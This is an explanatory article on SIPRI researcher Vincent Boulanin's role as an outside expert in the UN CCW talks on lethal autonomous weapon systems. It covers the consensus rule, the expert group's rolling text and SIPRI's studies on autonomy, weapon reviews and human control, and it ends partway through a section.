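# Vincent Boulanin and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

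## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and who takes part in them

Vincent Boulanin is a political scientist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence. For about a decade he has taken part as an outside expert in the United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments at the talks are trying to decide whether these weapons need their own rules and, if so, whether those rules should be legally binding. Boulanin has no vote, but he informs the delegates, as do many other researchers, campaigners and international officials.

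### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. States adopted it in Geneva in October 1980 and opened it for signature in 1981. It entered into force in December 1983 and now has 128 parties, according to the United Nations' official register entry for the treaty, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*.

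The convention itself contains general provisions. The limits on weapons are in separate protocols, five of which appear in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The treaty text published by the United Nations requires a state that joins to accept at least two protocols and allows it to accept others later. Parties to the CCW can therefore have quite different obligations.

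The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that any party may also propose a new protocol on a kind of weapon the existing ones don't cover. The protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war were added later in this way, and some states have proposed a sixth, on LAWS.

The obstacle is that the parties decide by consensus, which in CCW practice means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. This began as a habit. For decision-making, the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refer back to Article 8 of the treaty. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007) reports that the conference's French president said at its opening that the parties had always worked by consensus and had never decided anything by vote. The parties have since written the habit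 into the instructions for the LAWS talks. The current text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), requires the group to do its work and adopt its report by consensus.

The consensus rule lets a state that has no intention of accepting a protocol on LAWS stop all the others from adopting it, even though the protocol would bind only the states that chose to accept it. At the 2021 review conference, a few states blocked Ireland's proposal for consultations on incendiary weapons. Ireland complained that consensus had given "the power of veto to a small number of states", according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Defenders of the rule usually argue that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. In November 2024, Brazil acknowledged that advantage but said it should not excuse indefinite delay, according to Varella's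 *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

Governments can get around the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, without the consent of states that prefer to stay out, but the treaty does not bind those states. Governments that could not get what they wanted inside the CCW concluded the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 in this way.

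### From informal meetings to a rolling text

The CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss LAWS and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the process. Presentations by invited specialists took up most of the time, and Boulanin was one of the panellists in April 2016. The chairs wrote the meeting reports on their own responsibility, so the reports did not commit any government.

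In December 2016 the parties made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference*, a legal commentary written days later, recounts that Russia had resisted the step all week and that the decision went through only because Russia abstained. In the new format, discussion among states took the place that outside experts had held. The group had little power. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", whereas the group that produced the protocol on explosive remnants had been free to negotiate. The parties planned two weeks of meetings for 2017, with the date of the first week dependent on funding, but Digital Watch lists only one session that year, in November.

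The GGE has met every year since. By 2019 it had drawn up a list of guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed. They include the principles that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people, not machines, are responsible for their use. The next two rounds ended without agreed substantive conclusions, and the 2022 report was short. In 2023 the group went somewhat further, agreeing that states should limit the types of target these weapons may engage and the duration and scope of their operations, and should not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

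Later that year the parties gave the group the more ambitious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase made the task acceptable to everyone, because an instrument can be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case to report to the review conference in November 2026.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired this phase. At the second session of 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a single draft assembled from states' proposals, which he then revised between rounds. In a speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he later said it was meant to move delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technical detail. The draft had five parts, known as boxes, which covered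 what counts as a LAWS, how existing law applies, which uses to prohibit or restrict, how to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime, and who is accountable. Everything in it was provisional until states agreed on the whole text.

Many of the changes were small, but delegates cared about them a great deal. In the December 2025 version, the chair's team replaced "user" with "operator", dropped a passage defining "lethal", and moved the requirement of human control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to LAWS (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The last change bears on whether human control is a new obligation or a restatement of an old one. Another version followed in June 2026.

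The group adopted its final report, including its elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria welcomed it but complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. In November 2026 the review conference extended the talks to 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

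### The law, and the case of the Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that the United States Navy and others mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky, its computer picks out an object flying fast towards the ship, and the gun tracks the object and fires. The crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on and off, but no sailor approves the individual shots.

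Any use of the gun falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. These rules are not hard to meet when a warship alone at sea fires at an incoming missile, but they are harder to meet when airliners are overhead or fishing boats are in the line of fire. Because the gun cannot assess legality, the crew must do so beforehand, when it decides whether automatic fire is acceptable in that place and for how long.

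Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine, before fielding a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The CCW parties recalled this duty in their 2016 declaration. Each state conducts its own review. Reviewers of a gun that fires at anything matching a radar profile would need to know what besides the intended targets can match the profile, and how the system behaves when something does.

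Critics doubt that these existing duties are enough, and many of them ask for "meaningful human control". The term comes from Article 36, an NGO named after the review provision. It means that people must keep sufficient control over each use of force, but it is hard to decide how much is sufficient. A Phalanx crew knows roughly what the gun will shoot at, where and when, and can turn it off. If the crew left the same gun running for days beside a busy airport, it would know much less. The rolling text addressed this problem with the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which Le Poidevin (2026) quoted in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* while the draft was under discussion. The wording is sensible, but it largely leaves whoever judges the context to decide how much control is enough.

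The Phalanx naval gun is plainly an autonomous weapon if the test is whether a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. A Just Security commentary counted roughly 30 countries that had made or used weapons with this ability since 1980, and quoted the Red Cross to similar effect. But supporters of a ban had mostly spoken of "fully autonomous" weapons, which did not yet exist, and that description excludes the Phalanx. Although the commentary is unsympathetic to the ban campaign, it identified a real difficulty for campaigners, who had to explain why a future weapon would differ in kind from guns already on ships. The states that own such guns had their own reason for caution, since a broad definition could bring equipment they have relied on for decades under new rules.

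The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) leaned towards the broad reading. It characterized a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target parameters. Read plainly, this includes a Phalanx in automatic mode. A government that wanted to exclude the gun could argue that a radar measuring speed and heading detects an object without identifying it. Some observers at the chair's January 2026 consultation feared that the word "identify" would narrow the description in this way. The government could also argue that a gun aimed at missiles is not "lethal" in the intended sense. Counting as a LAWS would not make the gun illegal, because the prohibitions were in a different part of the draft. A weapon that met the description could remain lawful if its users kept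 adequate control.

### Who may speak and who decides

Only the parties to the CCW can adopt or block a decision. Other states, international organizations and NGOs may attend as observers, according to the United Nations' *Meetings and documents*.

Observers' rights vary by type of organization. Under the 2006 rules, UN bodies and the International Committee of the Red Cross could take part in the deliberations of the conference and its subsidiary organs, the Red Cross expressly so that states could draw on its expertise. NGOs could attend public meetings and supply papers at their own cost. They could speak in plenary only if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved, and working groups generally met in private. Research institutes take part on the same terms as campaign groups. The December 2016 participants' list names SIPRI in the same paragraph as Human Rights Watch,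 Harvard Law School and Save the Children. Several of the NGOs spoke in that year's general exchange of views, but SIPRI is not among the recorded speakers.

Russia has tried to restrict even these limited rights. In November 2023 it argued that observers should speak only in informal mode (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). A year later it said it would confirm the rules only if each NGO spoke once, informally, after states had finished with every substantive item. It argued that the chapter on observers was vague and that some observers had made political speeches. Austria replied that delegations could already raise a point of order against such speeches, and that the Red Cross and NGOs had been instrumental in creating the CCW. The United States, Germany, Peru and others also rejected the Russian terms. With no agreement, the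 whole 2024 meeting went ahead informally. The dispute was still unresolved on 16 November 2026, when Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the review conference, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

Much of the contact between experts and delegates happens outside the formal meeting. The chair held separate online consultations for observers, though Human Rights Watch had objected in 2024 to separating them from the states. Delegates may also attend side events, which are briefings held alongside the official session but not part of the negotiation. The UNODA page for 2026 lists a briefing on military procurement that SIPRI held with Canada's defence department on 3 March. During the late summer session, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran breakfast workshops on battlefield scenarios.

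### SIPRI and Boulanin

SIPRI, founded in 1966, is an independent institute that researches conflict, armaments and disarmament. It works from open sources, which outsiders can obtain and check, so diplomats can cite its studies without relying on another government's intelligence. This limits what it can learn about weapons, because armed forces and manufacturers keep much of what matters about a system's software secret. SIPRI does not attend the talks as a campaign, unlike Stop Killer Robots, the NGO coalition that lobbies for a treaty.

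Boulanin completed a doctorate in political science at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris in 2014 and joined SIPRI later that year. The talks began the same year with the first informal meeting on LAWS. He is now a senior researcher and directs SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, according to *GC REAIM Expert*, a profile on the website of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The profile lists him as lead author of SIPRI reports on human control and on the legal limits of autonomous weapons, and mentions that he has briefed the UN Security Council and presented to the GGE.

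## Boulanin's recorded appearances in Geneva

Boulanin's earliest dated appearance at the LAWS talks was in April 2016, when he gave a presentation as an invited expert in an official session. He did so again in November 2017. Most of his later appearances were at side events, which carry less weight because SIPRI chose the subject and the panel, and delegates came only if they were interested.

### Invited talks in the official sessions

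Boulanin had joined SIPRI by the second informal meeting of experts in April 2015, but the institute's speakers there were two of his colleagues. *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015), a page from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists Sibylle Bauer on 15 April, in a session on the characteristics of autonomous weapons, and Ian Anthony on 17 April, in one on transparency. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), by the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, Anthony said that SIPRI had found little public information about the development of these weapons, though more might exist. He suggested that governments collect such information systematically and look at how weapons already in use select and attack their targets.

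A year later Boulanin came to Geneva with a project along those lines. The third informal meeting opened on 11 April 2016, and from three to six that afternoon it held a session called "Mapping autonomy" under the French ambassador Alice Guitton. UNODA's programme lists Boulanin among six speakers. The others were David Hyunchul Shim of the South Korean university KAIST, Heather Roff of Oxford and Arizona State universities, Markus Höpflinger of the Swiss defence department, Didier Danet of the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, and Leon Kester of TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. The organisers asked for the session to cover current civilian and military developments, case studies of systems at sea, in the air and on land, and transparency.

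Wareham (2016) summarizes Boulanin's talk in one sentence in *Report on Activities*. Boulanin described a project SIPRI was carrying out that year to "produce an evidence-based picture of current developments" in military autonomy, so he was announcing research more than reporting results. Roff gave examples of autonomy in existing weapons, and Shim described the international spread of drones. Höpflinger discussed swarms and human-machine teams, and Kester discussed systems that learn and adapt. Danet defined a LAWS as a system that can move freely, can aim and fire a lethal weapon, and operates in total autonomy.

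A survey of existing technology had political implications, because a list of weapons that already do part of what LAWS would do makes it harder to treat the subject as one for the distant future. During that week 16 governments, among them the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel, said that LAWS did not exist yet. In the discussion after the talks, Egypt asked what the difficulty was in banning the weapons first if everyone agreed that they did not exist. Japan wondered why armed forces would need a system that might escape its operators' control. China remarked that the experts described the systems as safe by design, while others, including Stephen Hawking, feared that artificial intelligence could end the human race. Wareham recorded the questions but not the panel's replies.

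The German ambassador Michael Biontino, who chaired the meeting, invited 34 experts he thought worth hearing, but they were not necessarily neutral. Five, including Roff, belonged to Stop Killer Robots, which had sent Biontino a binder of women experts to consider. Boulanin's place on the programme is good evidence that people in the field knew his work within two years of his arrival at SIPRI, but it does not set him apart from the other 33 experts.

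He sat on an official panel again when the GGE first met, on 13–17 November 2017. The session still included 24 outside experts, in four panels of six. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* (2017) lists Boulanin on the last panel, held on Friday 17 November, which dealt with questions spanning technology, military effects and law. The other panelists were Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE Standards Association, which writes technical standards for engineers; Reinhard Scholl of the International Telecommunication Union; Neil Sahota of IBM Watson and the University of California; Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR; and Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs.

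Boulanin spoke last of the six, at 11:12, for a little over eight minutes, according to the recording log in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017). He spoke again for almost three minutes after Sierra Leone, Britain and Brazil had taken the floor, and for about two minutes near the end. In total, he spoke for 13 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour session. The log lists only names and times, so it shows that he took part in an exchange with governments in the official meeting, but not what he told them.

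The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, showed states his draft report the day before the panel. He circulated an amended version on Friday afternoon, and they adopted the report at about seven that evening. Wareham (2018) recounts in *Report on Activities* that they fought most over the passage setting out the group's work for the following year. An expert who spoke on the last morning could have informed delegates for later rounds, but had little chance of changing that text.

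Experts had fewer such invitations after that. In 2018 the group heard experts on only two panels, one in April and one in August, with five places on each. Boulanin was on neither, according to the lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* (2018). India had argued for such a change in 2015, when it told the second informal meeting that the expert talks had been enriching, but that delegations might now need outside input less than time to find common ground among themselves.

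### Side events and briefings

SIPRI held no side event at the April 2016 meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016) lists briefings by UNIDIR, by Germany with the World Economic Forum, by a German research institute and by Stop Killer Robots. SIPRI launched *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report on the subject Boulanin had outlined in 2016, in the week the GGE opened in November 2017. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2017) lists a SIPRI side event on LAWS at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, from 1 to 3 p.m. on Wednesday 15 November, two days before Boulanin's panel. An undated SIPRI page, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems side event at the United Nations in Geneva*, names Boulanin and very probably refers to the same event.

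On 10 April 2018, the second day of that year's first GGE session, Boulanin moderated a SIPRI side event on Article 36 reviews. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), he opened by stressing that states should connect legal limits to the limits of the technology, then gave the floor to three speakers.

Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, complained that Article 36 offers little guidance on how to carry out a review and that few states had ever set up a procedure. She wanted reviewers to start early in a weapon's development and to consider the setting in which soldiers would use it. Richard Moyes of the NGO Article 36 argued that a review should ensure that people have several ways to control the weapon, so that it is clear who is responsible for what it does. Such control depends on accurate information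 about where the weapon will operate, for how long and against what, and he conceded that this information is not always available.

Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the context its engineers intended it for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. Perfect predictability is impossible, he said, so states should test extensively and train operators well. This unpredictability makes legal review difficult, because the reviewer has to judge the weapon before anyone knows exactly where it will be used. The audience also asked about this difficulty, since nobody can repeat the review on the battlefield.

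Legal reviews were also contested. In 2016 the United States had proposed that the CCW develop best practices for them as an interim step, whereas Stop Killer Robots thought that reviews and transparency were far from sufficient. A briefing on how to do reviews well therefore suited governments that preferred existing law to a new treaty. But Boulanin's panel also included Moyes, whose organisation belonged to the campaign. Moyes had described LAWS at the 2016 meeting as weapons operating without meaningful human control. Boulanin helped to frame the discussion as moderator, but he took neither side in his recorded remarks.

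He had a more prominent part in an online briefing for GGE delegates on 29 June 2021, at which SIPRI launched a report on autonomous weapons and IHL. (SIPRI's notice omits the year, but the report came out in 2021.) Felix Baumann, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, made the opening remarks. Boulanin then spoke alongside Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School and Maya Brehm of the Red Cross, with Bauer and Laura Bruun of SIPRI moderating. They discussed with the delegates what limits the law already places on these weapons, what part people must play in using them for an attack to be lawful, and whether the rules need clarifying or developing.

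The Swiss ambassador's presence shows that SIPRI could get a senior diplomat to open its event and had direct contact with the negotiators, but not that it shaped Swiss policy. At the 2016 meeting, five years before the briefing, Switzerland had already circulated a paper that called for a "compliance based approach" to LAWS and defined the weapons by the tasks they would take over from people under IHL. Switzerland could as easily have influenced SIPRI as the reverse, or the two may simply have been interested in the same questions.

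By 2026 Boulanin's work dealt more with how defence ministries operate internally. On 3 March he and Goussac, who had by then joined SIPRI, presented their report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* at a side event that SIPRI held with Canada's Department of National Defence during the GGE session. It was one of two side events that day, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026). Major Paul Owens described the Canadian department's approach to responsible use of military AI. Boulanin and Goussac said that states were changing their procurement procedures to get AI, including autonomous weapons, into service faster. They argued that this gave states a chance to build their legal duties and political promises into procurement, but only if they designed the new procedures to do so. In the discussion, participants asked for guidance on applying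 general principles in procurement.

SIPRI reported afterwards that its research had been welcomed as a timely contribution. However, SIPRI was describing an event it had organised, and it named no delegation that planned to do anything differently. The choice of partner is more informative, because a defence ministry that sends an officer to appear alongside a research institute presumably considers the institute useful, or at least safe to be associated with.

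### Colleagues in the room

Boulanin's colleagues now do much of SIPRI's work at the talks. Bruun, a research assistant at the time of the 2021 briefing, led the institute's side event on bias in autonomous weapons at the GGE on 5 March 2025. The event covered risks such as a system misidentifying people because its developers paid too little attention to gender, disability or culture. More than 70 people attended, according to SIPRI (2025), and the speakers came from SIPRI, the Red Cross and the governments of Pakistan, Panama and the United Kingdom. At the first GGE session in 2017, Pakistan and Panama had called for a ban on LAWS and the United Kingdom had opposed one. A research institute can bring these three governments together to discuss a practical legal problem more easily than a campaign can.

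The German foreign ministry paid for the project on bias. Governments commonly fund research on arms control, but the source of the money is relevant when the researchers brief other governments in a negotiation where the funder has its own position.

Bruun, Goussac and Alexander Blanchard followed the debate for SIPRI at the GGE session of 1–5 September 2025. They shared SIPRI's ongoing work in private talks with individual states, notably Blanchard's project on how policy on autonomous weapons develops. They also presented a comparison between autonomous weapons and software that helps soldiers choose targets, along with conclusions from an expert workshop on bias. SIPRI's account does not mention Boulanin, although all three work in his programme.

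Private meetings like these are probably researchers' best chance to influence what a delegation does, because a diplomat can ask about the wording under negotiation that week without revealing a position to other delegations. They also leave almost no evidence. SIPRI did not name the states or describe their reactions, so nobody can trace a later change in the rolling text to one of these conversations. Boulanin's own contacts over the years left equally little evidence, and may have been much more frequent than his dated appearances suggest.

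### Statements from the floor and the June 2026 exchanges

The Reaching Critical Will lists for 2015, 2017 and 2018 include no statement from the floor by SIPRI, and neither does Wareham's account of the 2016 meeting. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, made a general statement each year from 2015 to 2017, and academics from several universities spoke in 2018. SIPRI therefore seems to have chosen not to speak in those years. Organisations usually use general statements to tell governments what they ought to do, and an institute that wants to work with all governments may prefer to give its advice elsewhere.

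In June 2026, Boulanin delivered a statement at a UN meeting outside the CCW, the first informal exchanges on AI in the military domain. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held them in Geneva on 15–17 June. They covered military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, opened them together with representatives of the Netherlands and South Korea.

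Three people spoke there for SIPRI. Blanchard discussed the companies active in military AI at a side event that SIPRI organised with three UN bodies. Goussac drew on the procurement report in a panel on the life cycle of military AI, from sale and procurement to decommissioning. In a panel session on AI and other technologies, Boulanin talked about how people could misuse AI to help produce weapons, including biological and chemical ones. He also gave a separate statement in the session on the next steps for talks between governments, making three observations about the governance of autonomous weapons and the implications of AI for international peace and security.

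## The studies SIPRI prepared for delegations

Much of what Boulanin told delegates in Geneva came from studies that SIPRI had written for them. In this work SIPRI acted as a knowledge broker, gathering what specialists know and putting it in a form that decision-makers can use, without taking part in the decision. The CCW delegates had good reason to want this help, because few diplomats combine an engineer's knowledge of how target-recognition software fails, a lawyer's knowledge of what makes an attack disproportionate, and an officer's knowledge of how crews use their weapons in practice.

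Governments also disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon, and Boulanin (2015) compared their definitions in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*. Britain called a system autonomous only if it could understand a situation as well as a human, which no existing weapon could do. The American definition was broad enough to cover several weapons already in service. Several states asked for more work on what autonomy meant, and Boulanin (2016) responded with a primer, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It was the first paper from the project he had described in Geneva that April, which was meant to give delegates a "reality check".

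Even as a broker, SIPRI chose which questions to answer. The primer assumed that efforts to control LAWS would "remain premature" until people better understood the technology, its existing uses and the forces driving or limiting it. Governments in no hurry could welcome this assumption, but those that wanted an immediate ban had no reason to accept it.

### The 2017 mapping study

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) presented the project's results and had the same main title as the primer. Boulanin wrote it with Maaike Verbruggen, a research assistant at SIPRI, for diplomats and members of civil society who followed the talks. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the work.

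The researchers read the technical literature, interviewed experts and reviewed military research programmes. The most original part of the study was a dataset of military systems, which concentrated on twelve large arms-producing countries: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Israel, India, Japan and South Korea. A system qualified if it had some autonomy in at least one of five areas: moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, working with other systems or troops, and maintaining itself, for example by detecting its own faults. The researchers recorded each system's purpose, users, stage of development and autonomous functions. They drew on trade guides, company websites, news reports, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos, tried to find three independent sources for each system, and used a colour code to show how reliable the information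 was.

By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems. Of these, 175 were weapons, 195 were unarmed, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 11 were armed. The researchers included unarmed systems partly because somebody might arm them later.

The researchers counted functions, which let them avoid the dispute over which weapons to call "autonomous". A drone may land by itself while a person chooses every target, and few people worry about autonomous landing. Movement was the most common use of autonomy, found in 277 systems. At least 154 systems used it for some part of targeting, at least 56 for intelligence and 55 for cooperation with other systems or troops.

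In 50 of the 154 systems with autonomous targeting functions, the software helped to find or track targets but a person decided whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. The researchers could not establish whether 31 more could attack by themselves. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all of them unarmed, that passed on information about targets.

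Most of the 49 defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, as the Phalanx does. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Active protection systems, a smaller version for armoured vehicles, shoot at approaching rockets and missiles too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The researchers found 17 models of these systems, seven of them in use. They also found three models of sentry gun, from Israel and South Korea, whose software could detect a person but not tell a soldier from a civilian.

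Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target, were the only offensive weapons in the dataset that could find and attack targets by themselves. Four operational models could do this, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K.

The software in these weapons was fairly crude. It identified targets by comparing sensor readings with stored descriptions, such as a tank's shape and height or a missile's speed. Bad weather and cluttered surroundings led to more mistakes. Machine learning had the potential to improve recognition, but its use in weapons was still experimental in 2017, and engineers could not reliably predict how a trained system would respond to unfamiliar data.

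The study also did not assume that human supervision would prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and emitting a civilian signal, but the crew mistook it for an attacking warplane and decided to fire.

The figure of 49 is best read as a minimum for 2017. Besides the 31 doubtful cases, the dataset left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes because there were too many to survey. That excluded Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile already in service that could search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and choose among them. Open sources also revealed little about how weapons ranked their targets or what rules their crews followed. Researchers could often learn that a weapon had an automatic mode but not when its users switched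 it on, which matters more to lawyers.

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their study with eight recommendations for the GGE. They wanted delegates to discuss autonomy in weapon systems instead of LAWS as a category, and to ask how autonomy changes human control instead of focusing on "full" autonomy, which armed forces did not necessarily want. They suggested working through real cases, beginning with loitering munitions. They also wanted delegates to hear from carmakers and aircraft manufacturers, which already had to test automated systems whose failure could kill people.

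Some delegations feared that a new protocol would hamper civilian research, as Boulanin (2016) noted in *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The final report answered that civilian and military work usually diverge late in development, so it recommended applying any controls at that stage and leaving basic research alone.

### The dispute over legal reviews

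Boulanin's 2015 paper on Article 36 reviews, the legal checks on new weapons, grew out of a two-day seminar that SIPRI held in Stockholm that September with German funding. Officials from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States compared their procedures under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. SIPRI published the paper to inform the CCW talks.

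A reviewer first asks whether a treaty or customary rule already bans the weapon. If none does, the reviewer applies the general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. If no rule is relevant, the reviewer turns to the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". For autonomous weapons, Boulanin added a checklist covering whether the weapon can comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, what restrictions on its use would compensate if it cannot, and whether anyone would be responsible if it killed unlawfully.

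Answering these questions required expensive tests, and the ones engineers had were not good enough. The paper quoted the US Air Force's chief scientist, whose office had reported that existing methods could certify only fairly low levels of autonomy. There was also no agreed pass mark. A weapon might recognize a lawful target 80 per cent of the time, and whether that was good enough depended on where its users planned to deploy it.

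Boulanin found that only 12 to 15 of the 174 parties to Additional Protocol I were known to have a mechanism for reviewing weapons, and that no international body oversaw the results. Sweden had reviewed weapons since 1974 and Germany had set up a permanent review group in 2005, but both bodies could only advise. Boulanin concluded that states should share their methods so that more of them could start reviewing weapons.

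SIPRI then collected some of those methods in the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) sent governments a questionnaire and described the procedures of nine states: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The compendium was useful to an official setting up a review from nothing. But all nine were Western states, five of which had attended the 2015 seminar, so it did little to show how Russia, China, India or Israel judged their own weapons.

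Governments that conduct weapon reviews tend to value them. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) said the reviews assured commanders, soldiers, the public and allies that British weapons were lawful. It also described a 2015 forum where states compared their practices, so Boulanin was supporting a kind of cooperation that had already begun.

The NGO Article 36 wanted better reviews too. Its publications list, *Weapons reviews*, includes a 2012 call for more openness in British reviews and a September 2015 call for stronger reviews worldwide. In April 2016, however, it argued that states should discuss weapon reviews separately from LAWS. In the week the GGE first met, Article 36 published *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes*, in which Minor (2017) argued that states should first adopt a treaty requiring meaningful human control, which national reviews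 could then help to enforce.

The NGO had the stronger argument. A review checks whether a weapon complies with existing law, so it cannot settle a dispute about what the law should be. Boulanin did not claim that it could, and his count of 12 to 15 states was a good reason not to rely on reviews alone.

### Three kinds of limit on a loitering munition

When the GGE affirmed its guiding principles in 2019, it still wanted to clarify "the type and degree of human–machine interaction required". SIPRI and the Red Cross held a workshop on that question in Stockholm on 17–18 June 2019, which the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) presented the results a year later, mainly for government officials working on law, arms control, defence and foreign affairs.

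The report traced the difficulty to the fact that something in the surroundings triggers the attack, so the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. To make up for this uncertainty, the authors proposed controls on the weapon, the environment in which soldiers use it, and how people supervise it.

A munition like the Harpy shows how these limits work together. It flies to an area that its operators have chosen, searches for radar signals and dives into a radar that matches its program. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours. An army could restrict such a weapon to the signals of particular air-defence radars, confine it to a few square kilometres and cut its flight to half an hour. It could also program the munition to self-destruct if it left the area. These limits would make the weapon more predictable, but it would still attack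 a matching radar even if the radar stood beside a hospital.

The army would therefore also have to consider where it used the munition. At sea it could declare an exclusion zone, and on land it could put up barriers and warn people to leave. But an enemy's radars usually stand on ground the attacker does not control, so the army might have to keep the munition away from any area where it could not rule out the presence of civilians.

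As another safeguard, an operator could watch the target over a video link and call off the attack. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in control when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. But the operator needs time to react and a working link, which troops defending a radar have good reason to jam. An army that expects jamming has to rely more on narrowly defined targets, short flights and automatic self-destruction. Operators also lose concentration and tend to trust computers too readily. Boulanin and colleagues warned that if operators approve the machine's choices without scrutiny, a supposedly remote-controlled weapon may in effect be autonomous.

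Workshop participants considered hypothetical weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination of limits that suited every case, though nearly all cases needed all three kinds of limit. The authors thought weapons aimed at people would probably always need close human supervision or outright remote control, since a soldier can surrender at any moment. They thought an army might be able to use weapons aimed at objects without supervision in a few narrow circumstances.

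The report reduced this to two requirements. Users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where they use it, and they must exercise their own judgement in each attack. This is a sensible guide for a commander, but the report set no maximum flight time or area. Negotiators who wanted a rule precise enough to expose a violation would still have had to agree on those limits.

### From the law to the contract

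*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) focused on what IHL already requires of people who use autonomous weapons. SIPRI said the reach of the existing rules was still disputed or underexplored in key respects, and offered the report to help states "form and express their views".

That modest aim addressed a weak point in the talks. Governments that opposed a treaty said existing law was enough, but this claim meant little unless they could say what the law required of a person launching a weapon that would operate for hours over a large area. The 2020 report had already given part of the answer, which was that the duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and that careful work by designers years earlier cannot replace those people's judgement at the time.

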